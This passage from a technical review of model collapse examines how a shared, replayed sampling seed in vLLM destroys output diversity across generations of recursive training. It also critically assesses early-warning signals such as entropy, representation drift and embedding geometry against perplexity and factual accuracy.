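w(p) = exp(−x(1 − p)/p).

The formula holds because the smallest ratio of draw to probability among the other tokens is exponential, with rate 1 − p. The token wins if that ratio is larger than x/p. A token with probability 0.125 and a draw of 0.1 wins about half the time instead of an eighth.

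The feedback then takes four steps:

1. A developer passes vLLM a batch of prompts with one set of sampling options, including a seed. vLLM applies the options to every prompt and gives each request its own random number generator, and all these generators start from the same seed.
2. At each position, every request therefore uses the same draws. A token with a very small draw at position 14 has an advantage at position 14 in every continuation, whatever the prompt.
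3. The developer trains the next generation on these texts, which raises the probability of the tokens that won.
4. The next generation samples with the same seed, so the same tokens get the same small draws at the same positions. Their probabilities are now higher, so they win more often.

Liu and Han describe steps 3 and 4 with a simplified equation, in which training moves a token's probability part of the way from p towards w(p). If it moved halfway each time, the token with probability 0.125 and draw 0.1 would appear at that position in 50% of continuations at generation 0, then in 80%, 92% and 97%. If the draws changed every generation, the average change would be zero, because the average of w(p) over all possible draws is p.

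The generated texts support this account. Before any recursive training, StableLM-2-1.6B wrote the token for "in" at position 14 in 262 of 800 continuations, compared with about five expected from the token's rate at other positions. Liu and Han also reconstructed the sampler's random draws from the seed and reran a sample of continuations from two models. This reproduced at least 97% of the tokens that had been sampled without being the most probable choice, compared with 4% when they used draws from a different seed.

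### Four ways to assign seeds

To separate sharing from replay, Liu and Han compared four rules for assigning seeds. In each generation, the model continued 4,200 short prompts from Wikipedia, and they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the 2,100 continuations that passed a filter. The score, measured at generations 0 and 3, is distinct-4 over 800 pooled continuations.

| Seed rule | Shared by all requests? | Replayed every generation? | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
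|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seed throughout | Yes | Yes | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.983 → 0.051 |
| A new shared seed each generation | Yes | No | 0.981 → 0.955 | 0.983 → 0.981 |
| A permanent seed for each request | No | Yes | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |
| A new seed for each request and generation | No | No | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.999 → 1.000 |

Diversity collapsed only when the random draws were both shared and replayed. Liu and Han tested eight models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. With the replayed shared seed, seven of them had diversity scores between 0.045 and 0.38 at the end of generation 3, compared with 0.98 or above with independent seeds. The eighth, SmolLM2-1.7B, fell only to 0.969 with the replayed seed.

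In StableLM-2-1.6B, the phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" occurred in 2 of 800 continuations at generation 0, then in 16, then 577, then all 800. None of the prompts contained it. The sampler used a repetition penalty, and the filter removed continuations with too many repeated word pairs, but neither stopped the phrase from spreading because both check one continuation at a time and the phrase was repeated across continuations.

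Changing the shared seed each generation only reduces the risk. In longer runs that did this, one phrase appeared in 15% of StableLM-3B's continuations by generation 8, and another appeared in 30% of Minitron-4B's. Sharing the seed among only some requests doesn't protect the others. When 30% of StableLM-3B's requests used the replayed seed, their distinct-4 fell to 0.37 by generation 3, while the other requests stayed at 0.98. By generation 5, the other requests had fallen to 0.83 because the model had learned the phrases from its training data.

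The damage therefore starts in the sampler but ends up in the model's weights, and correcting the seed by generation 3 doesn't restore the original model. Liu and Han resampled from the generation-3 weights of the replayed StableLM-2-1.6B run, using a separate seed for each request. Distinct-4 recovered from 0.15 to 0.82, but the phrase that had filled every continuation still appeared in 46% of the new ones.

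### What the seed result changes

Any report that a language model lost most of its variety within a few generations should now include a check of the sampling code. Liu and Han found this pattern in *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), a study that recursively fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2-27B. The study's script sends vLLM 64 identical empty prompts at a time and requests 64 continuations of each. vLLM uses a different seed for each continuation of a prompt but reuses the same seeds for the next prompt. When Liu and Han ran this call with a small stand-in model, they got 64 distinct texts, each appearing 64 times.

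The released Gemma data contain similar copies. One file from the second round of training has 12,531 rows but only 907 distinct responses. Three quarters of the rows are responses that occur between 54 and 60 times each. The fault doesn't explain how often other responses occur, and it's impossible to tell from the data how many copies the model would have produced without the fault, so the effect on the project's conclusions is unknown. Liu and Han did not check which other reports of rapid collapse used a replayed seed.

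The finding doesn't explain model collapse in general. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which makes no random draws. Srivastava generated text with different software and did not replay the same seed across generations, so the vocabulary losses in those GPT-2 runs have another cause. Liu and Han also found a slow loss that didn't depend on the seed. At temperature 0.7, StableLM-2-1.6B's distinct-4 fell from 0.991 to 0.916 over six generations with independent seeds, and runs with the replayed seed ended within 0.02 of that value.

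Most combinations of model and seed rule had only one run. All the experiments used prompts from Wikipedia and the same training procedure, and most lasted three generations, so they provide little evidence about the effect of independent seeds over dozens of generations.

### Incoherent text that scores as diverse

Independent seeds prevented the shared phrases, but three of the eight models became incoherent anyway. The clearest case is Granite-3.3-2B, an IBM model.

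| Generation | Distinct-4 | Scorer perplexity | Continuations with a long run of symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.998 | 104 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.999 | 386 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.999 | 669 | 34% |
| 3 | 0.996 | 319 | 93% |

By generation 2 the text was incoherent strings of words, and by generation 3 it was mostly brackets and punctuation. Distinct-4 hardly changed, because arbitrary strings of words rarely repeat a four-word sequence. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹⁶ four-word sequences, so if every word were drawn at random with equal probability, a sample of any practical size would score almost exactly 1.

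In two Qwen models from Alibaba, distinct-4 improved even as the output turned into word lists and switched between languages. Qwen2.5-1.5B's distinct-4 rose from 0.933 to 0.992, while its scorer perplexity rose from 85 to 300.

Perplexity under a fixed scorer, GPT-2-large (a bigger version of GPT-2), detected the change in all three models. However, after rising, Granite's perplexity halved between generations 2 and 3 even though its text got worse, probably because loops of punctuation are easier to predict than word salad. A monitor that compared each generation only with the previous one would have recorded this drop as a recovery. The same rise and fall occurred in a second run with a different seed.

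Embedding drift also detected Granite's failure. Liu and Han used a fixed neural network to convert each continuation to a list of numbers, then averaged these lists over the generation. Drift is one minus the cosine of the angle between that average and generation 0's. By generation 3 it was 0.179 for Granite, compared with 0.0025 for StableLM-2-1.6B under the same seed rule. But StableLM-2-1.6B reached 0.182 when the replayed seed filled its output with a template. Drift can therefore reveal a large change, but it doesn't distinguish repetition from nonsense.

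### Separating sampler faults from model change

1. Save the complete sampling configuration with every generation's text: the decoder, temperature, truncation, penalties, software version and seeds. Include defaults from the model's own files, such as the repetition penalty that Srivastava found in an Alibaba model. If any setting changed when the score did, sample both generations again with identical settings.

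2. Check whether the code passes one seeded configuration to a whole batch, and whether that seed returns in later generations. In vLLM, the remedy is to derive each request's seed from the run, the generation and the request number. Leaving the seed out also makes requests within a batch independent.

3. Use different prompts and count the continuations whose first three words match another continuation's. In five untrained base models, Liu and Han found matches in 6% to 9% of continuations with a shared seed and at most 0.3% with separate seeds. A high rate at generation 0 points to the sampler, since recursive training hasn't started.

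4. Count exact duplicates, and record the share of continuations that contain the most common four-word sequence. Shared openings alone can miss a template: in the collapsed StableLM-2-1.6B run, only 12% of continuations shared their opening although all of them contained the same phrase.

5. Sample again from the suspect model with a separate seed for each request, then sample from generation 0 with the suspect configuration. If the suspect model's diversity returns completely, the sampler caused the loss. If it returns only in part, the model has learned some of the repetition.

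6. To find out what caused learned repetition, rerun the loop from generation 0 with independent seeds. Ignore very small differences between runs. Even when Liu and Han repeated a run with the same seed, distinct-4 at generation 3 changed by up to 0.017.

7. Read a random sample of continuations, and check scorer perplexity and the share with long runs of symbols against generation 0. A distinct-4 near 1 rules out widespread repetition of four-word sequences, but the text may still be nonsense.

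## Testing whether entropy falls before visible damage

Once sampler faults are ruled out, a fall in next-token entropy reflects a change in the model. Whether that fall comes before the damage depends heavily on how researchers define each.

### How to measure lead time

1. Choose the signal, the measure of damage and a threshold for each before looking at the results. Decide whether one crossing is enough or the value must stay past the threshold.
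2. For each run, record the first generation at which each measure crosses its threshold. This is its onset.
3. Subtract the signal's onset from the damage's onset. If the run ends before any damage appears, the lead time is unknown, and the run belongs in a separate count.
4. Repeat the run with several seeds and report the lead time for each one. The medians of the two onsets can differ by two generations even if the signal gave no warning in some runs.
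5. Apply the same thresholds to runs that don't collapse, such as runs on human text only, to check for false alarms.

The four-token example ("They walked down to the") shows how much the thresholds matter. Suppose each generation samples at temperature 0.7 without truncation, and the next generation learns the resulting distribution exactly.

| Generation | Entropy | Share of starting entropy | Reference perplexity | Relative to start |
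|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.75 bits | 100% | 3.4 | 1.0× |
| 1 | 1.52 bits | 87% | 3.5 | 1.03× |
| 2 | 1.16 bits | 66% | 3.9 | 1.2× |
| 3 | 0.73 bits | 42% | 5.3 | 1.6× |
| 4 | 0.35 bits | 20% | 9.3 | 2.8× |
| 5 | 0.12 bits | 7% | 22.4 | 6.7× |

Entropy falls below half its starting value at generation 3. This is one generation before visible damage if damage means doubled perplexity, and two generations before if it means a fivefold rise.

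Entropy moves first here because generation 0 matches human text, so its cross-entropy on that text starts at a minimum, where small changes in the probabilities have little effect. Its entropy does not start at a minimum, so it falls roughly in proportion to a small change, while cross-entropy rises in proportion to the square of the change. A real model never matches human text exactly, but training brings it closer to that minimum. Entropy should therefore have some lead over cross-entropy whenever a loop samples at a low temperature, even if the loop never does much harm.

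A looser threshold on the signal gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* reports an ecological experiment in which a threshold of one standard deviation gave warnings up to 16 days ahead, but more than half of the alarms were false positives. At two standard deviations, the false-positive rate was about 10%, and the method detected at most 65% of the real cases.

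Results can also depend on when a study measures the signal. Mullett tested three proposed signs of collapse in a simulated film recommender: stronger amplification of disturbances, more persistent behaviour and less variety. At 50 steps, the horizon chosen in advance, all three differed slightly in the predicted direction. At 40 steps the amplification result reversed, and at 60 steps the other two differences disappeared. A researcher who chose the horizon after seeing the results could have reported any of these outcomes.

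### Zhang's experiment on children's stories

*Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026) provides the most direct test in language models of whether entropy falls before visible damage. Zhang defines silent collapse as a period in which a model deteriorates internally while perplexity and similar scores stay stable or improve. In the main experiment, Zhang trained a small language model on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories, with five random seeds. Synthetic text made up 25% of the training data in generation 1, 50% in generation 2, 75% in generation 3 and 100% from generation 4 on.

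The signal was "anchor entropy", the average next-token entropy on 2,000 fixed prompts. Its onset was the first generation in which it fell below half its generation 0 value. Damage began when reference perplexity rose above five times its lowest value so far and stayed above that level. The median onset was generation 4 for entropy and generation 6 for perplexity, and the median lead was two generations. Zhang reports that entropy crossed its threshold first in all five seeds.

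The published quartiles don't fit that last result if "first" means an earlier generation. The lower and upper quartiles were generations 4 and 6 for entropy onset, and both were generation 6 for perplexity onset. With five seeds and the usual definition of quartiles, at least two entropy onsets must be at generation 6 or later, and at most one perplexity onset can be after generation 6. So in at least one seed, the entropy onset did not come before the perplexity onset.

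The entropy rule also left some room for judgement. When entropy alone was "ambiguous", Zhang used the onset from either entropy or a second signal, representation drift, whichever came first. This choice can only lengthen the lead over visible damage. Someone monitoring a model would need to know in advance which cases count as ambiguous.

The training schedule may also explain the timing. The median onset of the entropy decline coincided with the first generation trained entirely on synthetic text. The sampler, set to a temperature of 0.7 and top-p of 0.9, also lowered entropy. In the four-token example, a model that learned this sampler's output exactly would drop from 1.75 to 1.21 bits in one round. The experiment can't show how much warning entropy would give if the synthetic fraction stayed constant or the sampler didn't favour likely tokens.

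All five of these runs collapsed, but none of Zhang's runs with less synthetic text did. Final entropy was about 2.1 in the healthy runs, compared with 0.32 in the collapsed ones. Zhang doesn't report how often the healthy runs crossed the entropy threshold earlier.

Damage in this experiment means worse prediction of human text. Zhang didn't test factual accuracy, so these lead times don't show whether entropy falls before a model starts getting facts wrong.

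### The GPT-2 table, recalculated

Zhang repeated the experiment with GPT-2 on WikiText-2 and published the values for each generation. One run had no intervention, and another kept 10% real text. The percentages below are each generation's entropy as a share of generation 0's.

| Generation | Entropy, no intervention | Perplexity, no intervention | Entropy, 10% real text | Perplexity, 10% real text |
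|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 (100%) | 30.9 | 3.48 (100%) | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 (88%) | 25.7 | 2.15 (62%) | 27.8 |
| 2 | 2.64 (76%) | 23.0 | 1.69 (49%) | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 (61%) | 25.2 | 1.71 (49%) | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 (36%) | 50.1 | 1.79 (51%) | 33.8 |
| 5 | 1.05 (30%) | 74.7 | 1.79 (51%) | 33.6 |
| 6 | 0.94 (27%) | 102.5 | 1.87 (54%) | 33.3 |
| 7 | 0.87 (25%) | 130.0 | 1.98 (57%) | 31.9 |
| 8 | 0.83 (24%) | 156.4 | 2.05 (59%) | 30.8 |
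| 9 | 0.80 (23%) | 181.5 | 2.10 (60%) | 30.4 |
| 10 | 0.78 (22%) | 208.0 | 2.21 (64%) | 29.7 |

Without intervention, entropy fell by almost a quarter over the first two generations, while perplexity improved from 30.9 to 23.0. Someone tracking only perplexity would have concluded that training was going well. If this run followed the same schedule as the TinyStories runs, at least half of its training text was still human-written at that point, which could explain why perplexity improved.

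Entropy crossed Zhang's threshold at generation 4. Depending on how damage is defined, that was anywhere from one generation after the damage appeared to at least seven generations before it.

| Damage begins when perplexity exceeds | Value | Onset | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its lowest value so far | 23.0 | Generation 3 | −1 |
| Twice its lowest value | 46.0 | Generation 4 | 0 |
| Twice its starting value | 61.8 | Generation 5 | 1 |
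| Five times its lowest value (Zhang's rule) | 115.0 | Generation 7 | 3 |
| Five times its starting value | 154.5 | Generation 8 | 4 |
| Ten times its lowest value | 230.0 | After generation 10 | At least 7 |

With Zhang's thresholds, the warning came three generations before visible damage. But perplexity had already more than doubled from its lowest value when the warning came, so anyone who counts that rise as damage would have had no advance warning.

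The run with 10% real text produces a false alarm under the same rules. Its entropy fell below half at generation 2, two generations earlier than in the run that collapsed. Its perplexity then peaked at 34.0, 10% above the starting value, and ended slightly below that value. Zhang describes the hidden phase of collapse as entropy below half while perplexity is still about equal to its starting value. In the GPT-2 table, only the run with 10% real text meets that description, and it recovered. In the collapsing run, perplexity was already 62% above its starting value by the time entropy was below half.

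Moving the entropy threshold doesn't solve the problem. With the threshold at 80% of the starting value, the collapsing run triggers an alarm at generation 2, two generations before its perplexity doubles from its lowest value. But the run with 10% real text triggers one at generation 1. A third run, in which Zhang reduced the synthetic fraction whenever entropy fell, triggers one at generation 3 even though its perplexity improved to about 21. At 40%, only the collapsing run triggers an alarm, but not until generation 4, the same generation in which its perplexity doubles.

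Entropy adds information that perplexity lacks. In the collapsing run, perplexity was almost the same at generations 1 and 3 (25.7 and 25.2), but entropy fell from 3.07 to 2.12. The gap between cross-entropy and entropy shows the change more clearly. It grew from about zero bits at generation 0 to 0.7 at generation 2 and 1.6 at generation 3. The conversion to bits treats the reported entropies as natural-log values, which they appear to be, since the natural logarithm of the starting perplexity is 3.43, close to the starting entropy of 3.48. This growing overconfidence began while perplexity was still improving. But with 10% real text, the gap was already 2.6 bits at generation 2, so it would also have raised a false alarm.

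The table gives one value per generation with no error bars and appears to cover a single run of each kind. This is enough to show that whether entropy falls before visible damage can depend on how damage is defined, but not to show how often entropy gives a useful warning.

### Representation drift and the image test

Representation drift measures how much a model's internal state changes from one generation to the next. For each anchor prompt, Zhang takes the list of numbers produced by the network's second-to-last layer, then averages these lists into one list z. The drift at generation g is

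S_g = (1/W) Σ ‖z_{g−k} − z_{g−k−1}‖² / (‖z_{g−k−1}‖² + ε),

where the sum runs from k = 0 to W − 1. W is the number of generation-to-generation changes in the average, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If z has two numbers and moves from (3, 4) to (3, 5), the squared distance is 1 and the squared length of the earlier list is 25, so the drift for that step is 0.04.

Zhang treats falling drift as a warning because a collapsing model has less and less room to change. By contrast, Liu and Han's embedding drift rises as a model deteriorates.

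Drift can also fall without collapse, because a model that has finished learning a stable dataset changes little between generations. Averaging over prompts before measuring the distance can hide real changes, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. A larger W smooths the curve but delays the signal, since it includes more of the earlier changes.

Zhang then tested whether entropy falls before visible damage in an image classifier, using 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Generation 0 learned from the correct labels. The previous model supplied half the labels for generation 1 and all of them from generation 2 on. Over 25 generations, accuracy peaked early and then declined. Zhang reports that entropy fell before the visible decline, but does not say when either decline began.

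The procedure itself forced entropy down. Zhang sharpened the model's labels at a temperature of 0.1, which turns a 60% to 40% split between two categories into 98% to 2% and reduces its entropy from 0.97 to 0.12 bits. A classifier trained on such labels learns to make more confident predictions whether or not the labels are correct. Zhang calls this a stress test, and it provides little evidence about a language model that samples at an ordinary temperature.

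### Sigma and the geometry of generated text

Measuring entropy on fixed prompts requires the model's probabilities. *SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a signal that needs only generated text. As in Liu and Han's drift measure, a fixed network converts each text to an embedding, here a list of 384 numbers. If the model's texts become more similar in subject and style, their embeddings become more similar too.

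To measure this, Gu and colleagues use the embeddings as the columns of a matrix M and compute the Gram matrix G = MMᵀ. Its eigenvalues measure how far the texts extend in each of 384 independent directions. The score is the logarithm of G's determinant, which equals the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues. For two texts with two-number embeddings, the determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram formed by the embeddings. For (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), it is 0.36, with a natural logarithm of −1.0. If the second embedding moves to (0.995, 0.1), the determinant drops to 0.01 and its logarithm to −4.6. Identical texts would have a determinant of zero, so they add a small constant to the matrix to keep the logarithm finite.

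Gu and colleagues trained OPT-125m on its own continuations of 1,000 extracts from software documentation for 50 generations, with no real text in the training data. They compared restarting from the original model every generation with carrying the trained weights forward. The table shows the change in the score since generation 0.

| Generation | Restarted from the original model | Weights carried forward |
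|---|---|---|
| 2 | −87 | −70 |
| 4 | −109 | −103 |
| 6 | −135 | −156 |
| 7 | −145 | −277 |
| 8 | −159 | −483 |
| 11 | −172 | −656 |
| 16 | −169 | −266 |
| 20 | −136 | −1,223 |
| 35 | −159 | −305 |
| 42 | −152 | −2,192 |
| 50 | −151 | −1,537 |

Dividing the totals by 384 makes them easier to interpret. By generation 50, the typical eigenvalue (the geometric mean) had fallen to about two-thirds of its starting value in the restarted run, and to 1/55 of it when the weights carried over.

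The score clearly separated the two runs in the end, but it looked similar in both for the first six generations. An alarm set at −100 would have gone off at generation 4 in both runs. An alarm set at −200 would have gone off at generation 7 only in the more severe run, but that threshold is easy to choose after seeing the results. The score can also recover temporarily. At generation 35 it rose from −1,323 to −305, then fell to −1,285 one generation later.

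Gu and colleagues say that this contraction can appear before obvious repetition in the text. Their evidence is a graph comparing the score with two measures of repetition, all three rescaled to run from 0 to 1. One of the repetition measures, the collision probability of word sequences, rose from 0.0001 to 0.097 in the run with carried-over weights.

A logarithmic score can appear to change earlier than a linear one even when both track the same quantity. Suppose the repetition measure doubled every five generations, rising from 0.0001 to about 0.1 over 50 generations. By generation 25, its logarithm would have completed half its total change, but the measure itself only about 3%. If both were rescaled to the same range and plotted together, the logarithm would seem to give early warning of the measure it was calculated from. A fair comparison would put both measures on a logarithmic scale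 or set a threshold for each in advance.

The reported correlations don't show which change comes first either, because they compare measures from the same generation. Gu and colleagues deliberately left out perplexity, and they didn't test accuracy or define when damage begins. Their results show that the score tracks loss of variety, but not that it changes before any measure of harm does. The restarted run isn't a healthy control, because the share of distinct word pairs in its output fell from 0.73 to 0.33.

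*SIGMA* also includes a second score, an upper limit that allows for texts left out of the calculation. In the restarted run, the two scores differed by 8 to 9 in every generation after the first, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. When weights were carried over, the second score jumped from −2 to +1,921 in one generation while the main score kept falling. The main score, calculated from the same number of texts each time, would be better for monitoring.

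### Critical slowing down

Besides a change in a measurement's level, such as falling entropy, the way the measurement fluctuates can also be a warning sign. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) describes systems that recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. Researchers have looked for this effect, called critical slowing down, in lakes, fisheries, the climate and other systems.

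Suppose random disturbances keep pushing a system away from its stable state, and a fraction a of each deviation remains one step later. If yₙ is the deviation at step n and εₙ is random noise with a variance of 1, then

yₙ₊₁ = a yₙ + σ εₙ,

and the long-run variance is σ² / (1 − a²). Near the tipping point, a approaches 1. With a = 0.5, half of a disturbance is gone after one step and the variance is 1.3σ². With a = 0.9, losing half takes almost seven steps and the variance is 5.3σ². With a = 0.99, it takes 69 steps and the variance is 50σ². Each value also resembles the one before it more closely, so the autocorrelation rises.

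Detecting changes in variance or autocorrelation requires many measurements. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) recommends at least 30 to 50 observations for each estimate, but a typical recursive-training experiment has about ten generations. The theory also assumes that some condition changes slowly while the system stays near a stable state. A model repeatedly trained on its own low-temperature output may have no such state and may move away from its starting point from the first generation on.

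Even with enough data, slower recovery isn't a universal warning sign. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews abrupt shifts that happen without it, including a model in which the variance of a prey population falls as extinction approaches. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the warning signs but have no tipping point. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* explains that recovery slows only in one particular direction, so a measurement that barely responds to movement in that direction can miss the slowing.

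### Does an abrupt collapse rule out a warning?

Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, argue that monitoring entropy can give no advance notice of model collapse. They represent a model as a probability distribution over N options. In each generation, sampling raises every probability to the power α, which is 1/T at temperature T, and a fraction β of outside data enters:

Pₜ₊₁(s) = (1 − β) Pₜ(s)^α / Σ Pₜ(s′)^α + β/N.

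Truong and Truong prove that the distribution in which all options are equally likely is stable only while α is below 1/(1 − β). With 50 options and β = 0.003, that threshold is 1.003, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.997. Just past the threshold, the long-run entropy drops by about 70% of its maximum. They conclude that because this drop is discontinuous, no slowing down comes before it.

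That conclusion conflicts with their own stability proof. Near the uniform distribution, each step multiplies a small deviation by (1 − β)α, which approaches 1 at the threshold. With β = 0.003, a deviation takes 7 generations to halve at a temperature of 1.1, 54 at 1.01 and 231 at 1. This slower recovery near the threshold is critical slowing down, which can occur even when the outcome is abrupt. Scheffer and colleagues developed the idea largely for abrupt shifts, and their worked example uses a transcritical bifurcation, the same type of threshold that Truong and Truong use in their proof about collapse times.

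A weaker version of the argument may still hold. In experiments with a small neural network, Truong and Truong found that the varied and collapsed states were both stable just below the threshold, so a large random disturbance could push a model into collapse before it reached the threshold. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes explain that no systematic slowing down precedes such noise-induced shifts.

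The assumptions limit how well either version applies to language models. The outside data in the equation are uniform, so every option is equally likely in the "healthy" state, which for a language model would be noise. If the outside data followed human word frequencies, a model sampling at temperature 1 would settle on those frequencies. The equation also describes a single distribution, while a language model has a different one for every context. If these narrowed at different times, the average entropy could decline gradually even if each one collapsed abruptly. Truong and Truong tested a two-layer transformer, but its vocabulary had only 50 tokens.

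The equation also assumes exact retraining at a fixed temperature, whereas a real model learns from a finite sample and may learn only part of the change. More importantly, the threshold separates different choices of settings, but someone monitoring a run has usually fixed the temperature already and needs to know how the model changes over time. Without outside data, the equation reduces to the calculation behind the four-token table at the start of this section. In that table, entropy falls steadily from the first generation, well before perplexity doubles.

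A direct test of critical slowing down would need many loops, run at temperatures closer and closer to the threshold. Researchers could disturb each model slightly, for instance with one batch of unusual text, and count the generations until its entropy returned to its previous level. Zhang found that later checkpoints are harder to repair with a small amount of human text, but that measures how far a model has deteriorated, not how quickly a stable one recovers.

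## Checking the signals against factual accuracy

Rising perplexity is of limited use as an early warning to someone mainly concerned with false statements, because a model can write fluent, varied answers and still get the facts wrong. Keisha and colleagues use the term "knowledge collapse" for a decline in factual accuracy while answers stay fluent and well formatted. They tracked entropy, perplexity and accuracy in the same recursively trained models, so the first two can be compared directly with accuracy.

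### An experiment with exam questions

The experiment used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B and 8,000 prompts of 64 tokens from WikiText-2. In each generation, the previous model's continuations replaced a fixed share of the human text (25%, 50% or 100%), and the next model trained for half a pass over the mixture. Some runs lasted 15 generations.

To test factual accuracy, the researchers took 100 questions from each of five subjects in MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The subjects were global facts, world religions, geography, US history and world history. The prompt listed the four possible answers without the letters A to D. The test therefore measures whether a model can recognise the right answer rather than recall it unaided, and random guessing would score 25% on average.

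Two further measures describe how the model answers. The greedy rate is the share of answers in which every token was the model's most probable choice. It rises with the model's confidence but falls as answers get longer. If the top token always has a probability of 0.9 and the software samples at temperature 1, a five-token answer is fully greedy 59% of the time and a 20-token answer only 12%. Answer-option bias is the share of answers that go to the option the model picks most often. If the right answers are spread evenly over four positions, a model that always picks the third has a bias of 100% and an accuracy of 25%, even though its greedy rate can be 100%.

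Keisha and colleagues divide the decline into three stages.

| Stage | Factual accuracy | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| A: knowledge preservation | Reliable | Follow the instructions |
| B: knowledge collapse | Falling | Still follow the format, often with high confidence |
| C: instruction-following collapse | 28% or less, close to guessing | Incoherent |

With 100% synthetic text, the model entered stage B within a few generations and then stage C. The entropy of its generated text fell rapidly as this happened, so both entropy and accuracy showed the decline. With 50% synthetic text, accuracy began to fall around the middle of the run, and with 25% it fell only late. In these two runs the models kept to the answer format, and entropy did not drop in the same way. An alarm based on entropy would have detected the collapse in the 100% run, where the output soon became obvious nonsense, but could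 have missed the loss of accuracy in the other two, where the output stayed readable.

The published curves come without a list of the generations at which each measure began to change, so they don't establish how long before accuracy falls, if at all, entropy changes. The main text defines the synthetic fraction as above, but one part of the appendix reverses it, which would make the "100%" run entirely human text. The main text is almost certainly right, because that run degraded the most. All the results come from one small model.

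### Confident errors and hesitant ones

The paper includes a table of answers to two questions over many generations. The history question comes with a passage about Hernando Cortés and asks what motivated the Spanish in the Americas. The right answer is "expanding territories under Spanish control", but the model later switches to "escaping oppression at home". The religion question asks what mudras in Buddhist art are. The right answer is "hand gestures", but the model sometimes answers "religious clothing". The history answers come from the run with 25% synthetic text, and the religion answers come from a run on general Wikipedia text.

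| Generation | History answer | Probability | Religion answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right | 0.999 | Right | 0.960 |
| 2 | – | – | Wrong | 0.509 |
| 4 | Right | 0.945 | Right | 0.844 |
| 6 | Wrong | 0.936 | Right | 0.714 |
| 8 | – | – | Right | 0.660 |
| 10 | Wrong | 0.982 | Wrong | 0.655 |
| 12 | Wrong | 0.957 | Wrong | 0.741 |
| 15 | – | – | Wrong | 0.176 |

On the history question, the answer changed between generations 4 and 6 while the probability barely moved, so confidence gave almost no warning of the error. On the religion question, the probability of the right answer fell from 0.844 to 0.660 before the lasting error began, which gave some warning. The paper's phrase for stage B, "confidently wrong", fits the history question much better than the religion question. Two questions are too few to show which pattern is more common.

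The history example also supplies the needed information in its passage, so the error may reflect worse reading comprehension rather than lost knowledge. The 100% run started with the wrong answer, at a probability of 0.907, even though all three runs began with the same unmodified model. That model can't give one answer a probability of 0.999 and a different answer 0.907 in response to the same prompt. The prompt, the software or the labelling must have differed, so this example doesn't show a loss of knowledge in the 100% run.

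### The same facts under different prompts

How soon accuracy collapses depends on how the question is asked. Keisha and colleagues compared three formats on US history, with a synthetic fraction of 50%.

| Format | Generation of collapse | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three solved examples, then the question | 6 | 0.41 |
| The question with lettered options | 7 | 0.58 |
| A request for a short answer, with unlettered options | 8 | 0.72 |

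The paper suggests that solved examples give the model more surface patterns to copy, which is plausible but untested. Its statistics are also inconsistent. The analysis covers 300 measurements, or 100 for each format if the design is balanced. The averages in the table would then give a between-format sum of squares of about 4.8, but the paper lists 0.27. The order of the formats may be right, but the experiment needs to be repeated to establish the size of the differences.

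A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model has lost the fact, so the format of the question matters. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear when someone rephrases the question from errors that recur in every phrasing. If any equivalent phrasing produces the right answer, the model can still access the knowledge without retraining. Evaluators who test only one format can therefore mistake a problem with following instructions for a loss of knowledge.

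### Scores that stayed calm or improved

In the 100% run, self-perplexity was stable from generation 5 to generation 10 while perplexity on held-out text rose. The model had become good at predicting its own faulty output, such as the loop about "neighboring kingdoms" from generation 8.

A score for factual content can fail too. Keisha and colleagues compared each response with the correct answer using an entailment model, which estimates the probability that one text logically implies another. In the 100% run, this score rose after the responses had turned into gibberish. They call the rise an "entailment illusion" and attribute it to long responses that happened to share words with the correct answers.

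Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, also rated the responses. In the 25% and 50% runs, its ratings fell from about 1.8 to 1.2. The paper gives the scale as 1 to 3 in one place and 1 to 5 in another, and even the first responses rated poorly on either scale. The direction of the change is informative, but the ratings can't be used to judge how good the answers were at the start.

### Training on text about religion

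In the third experiment, the researchers tested whether training on text about the test's subject could delay the decline. They ran the loop on Wikipedia passages about religion and compared the result with a loop on general text. Both models answered the world religions questions.

| Measure | Religion text | General text |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of generated text, start to end | 3.5 → 3.3 | 4.2 → 2.5 |
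| Perplexity reached | 35 | 170 |
| Accuracy lost per generation | 0.00054 | 0.00837 |

Here the same run did best on entropy, perplexity and accuracy. The paper describes the result as a fifteenfold improvement, but that ratio divides by a number close to zero. Over 15 generations, the fitted loss is less than one question in 100 for the religion text and about 13 in 100 for the general text, so a difference of 12 questions in 100 is a more useful summary. Each corpus had only one run, and the significance test treats that run's successive generations as separate observations, so it can't show how much a second run would differ.

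How the researchers chose the religion text matters more. They ranked passages by similarity to the MMLU religion questions, so the model may have kept training on material close to the test. They acknowledge that the benefit did not carry over to other subjects. They also kept only the best 100 passages, cut to about 64 tokens each, yet report packing them into 8,000 blocks of 64 tokens. Unless the description leaves something out, the text must have repeated about 80 times. Training on such a narrow corpus could keep entropy and perplexity steady even if the model forgot facts.

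### Other loops in which facts and signals diverge

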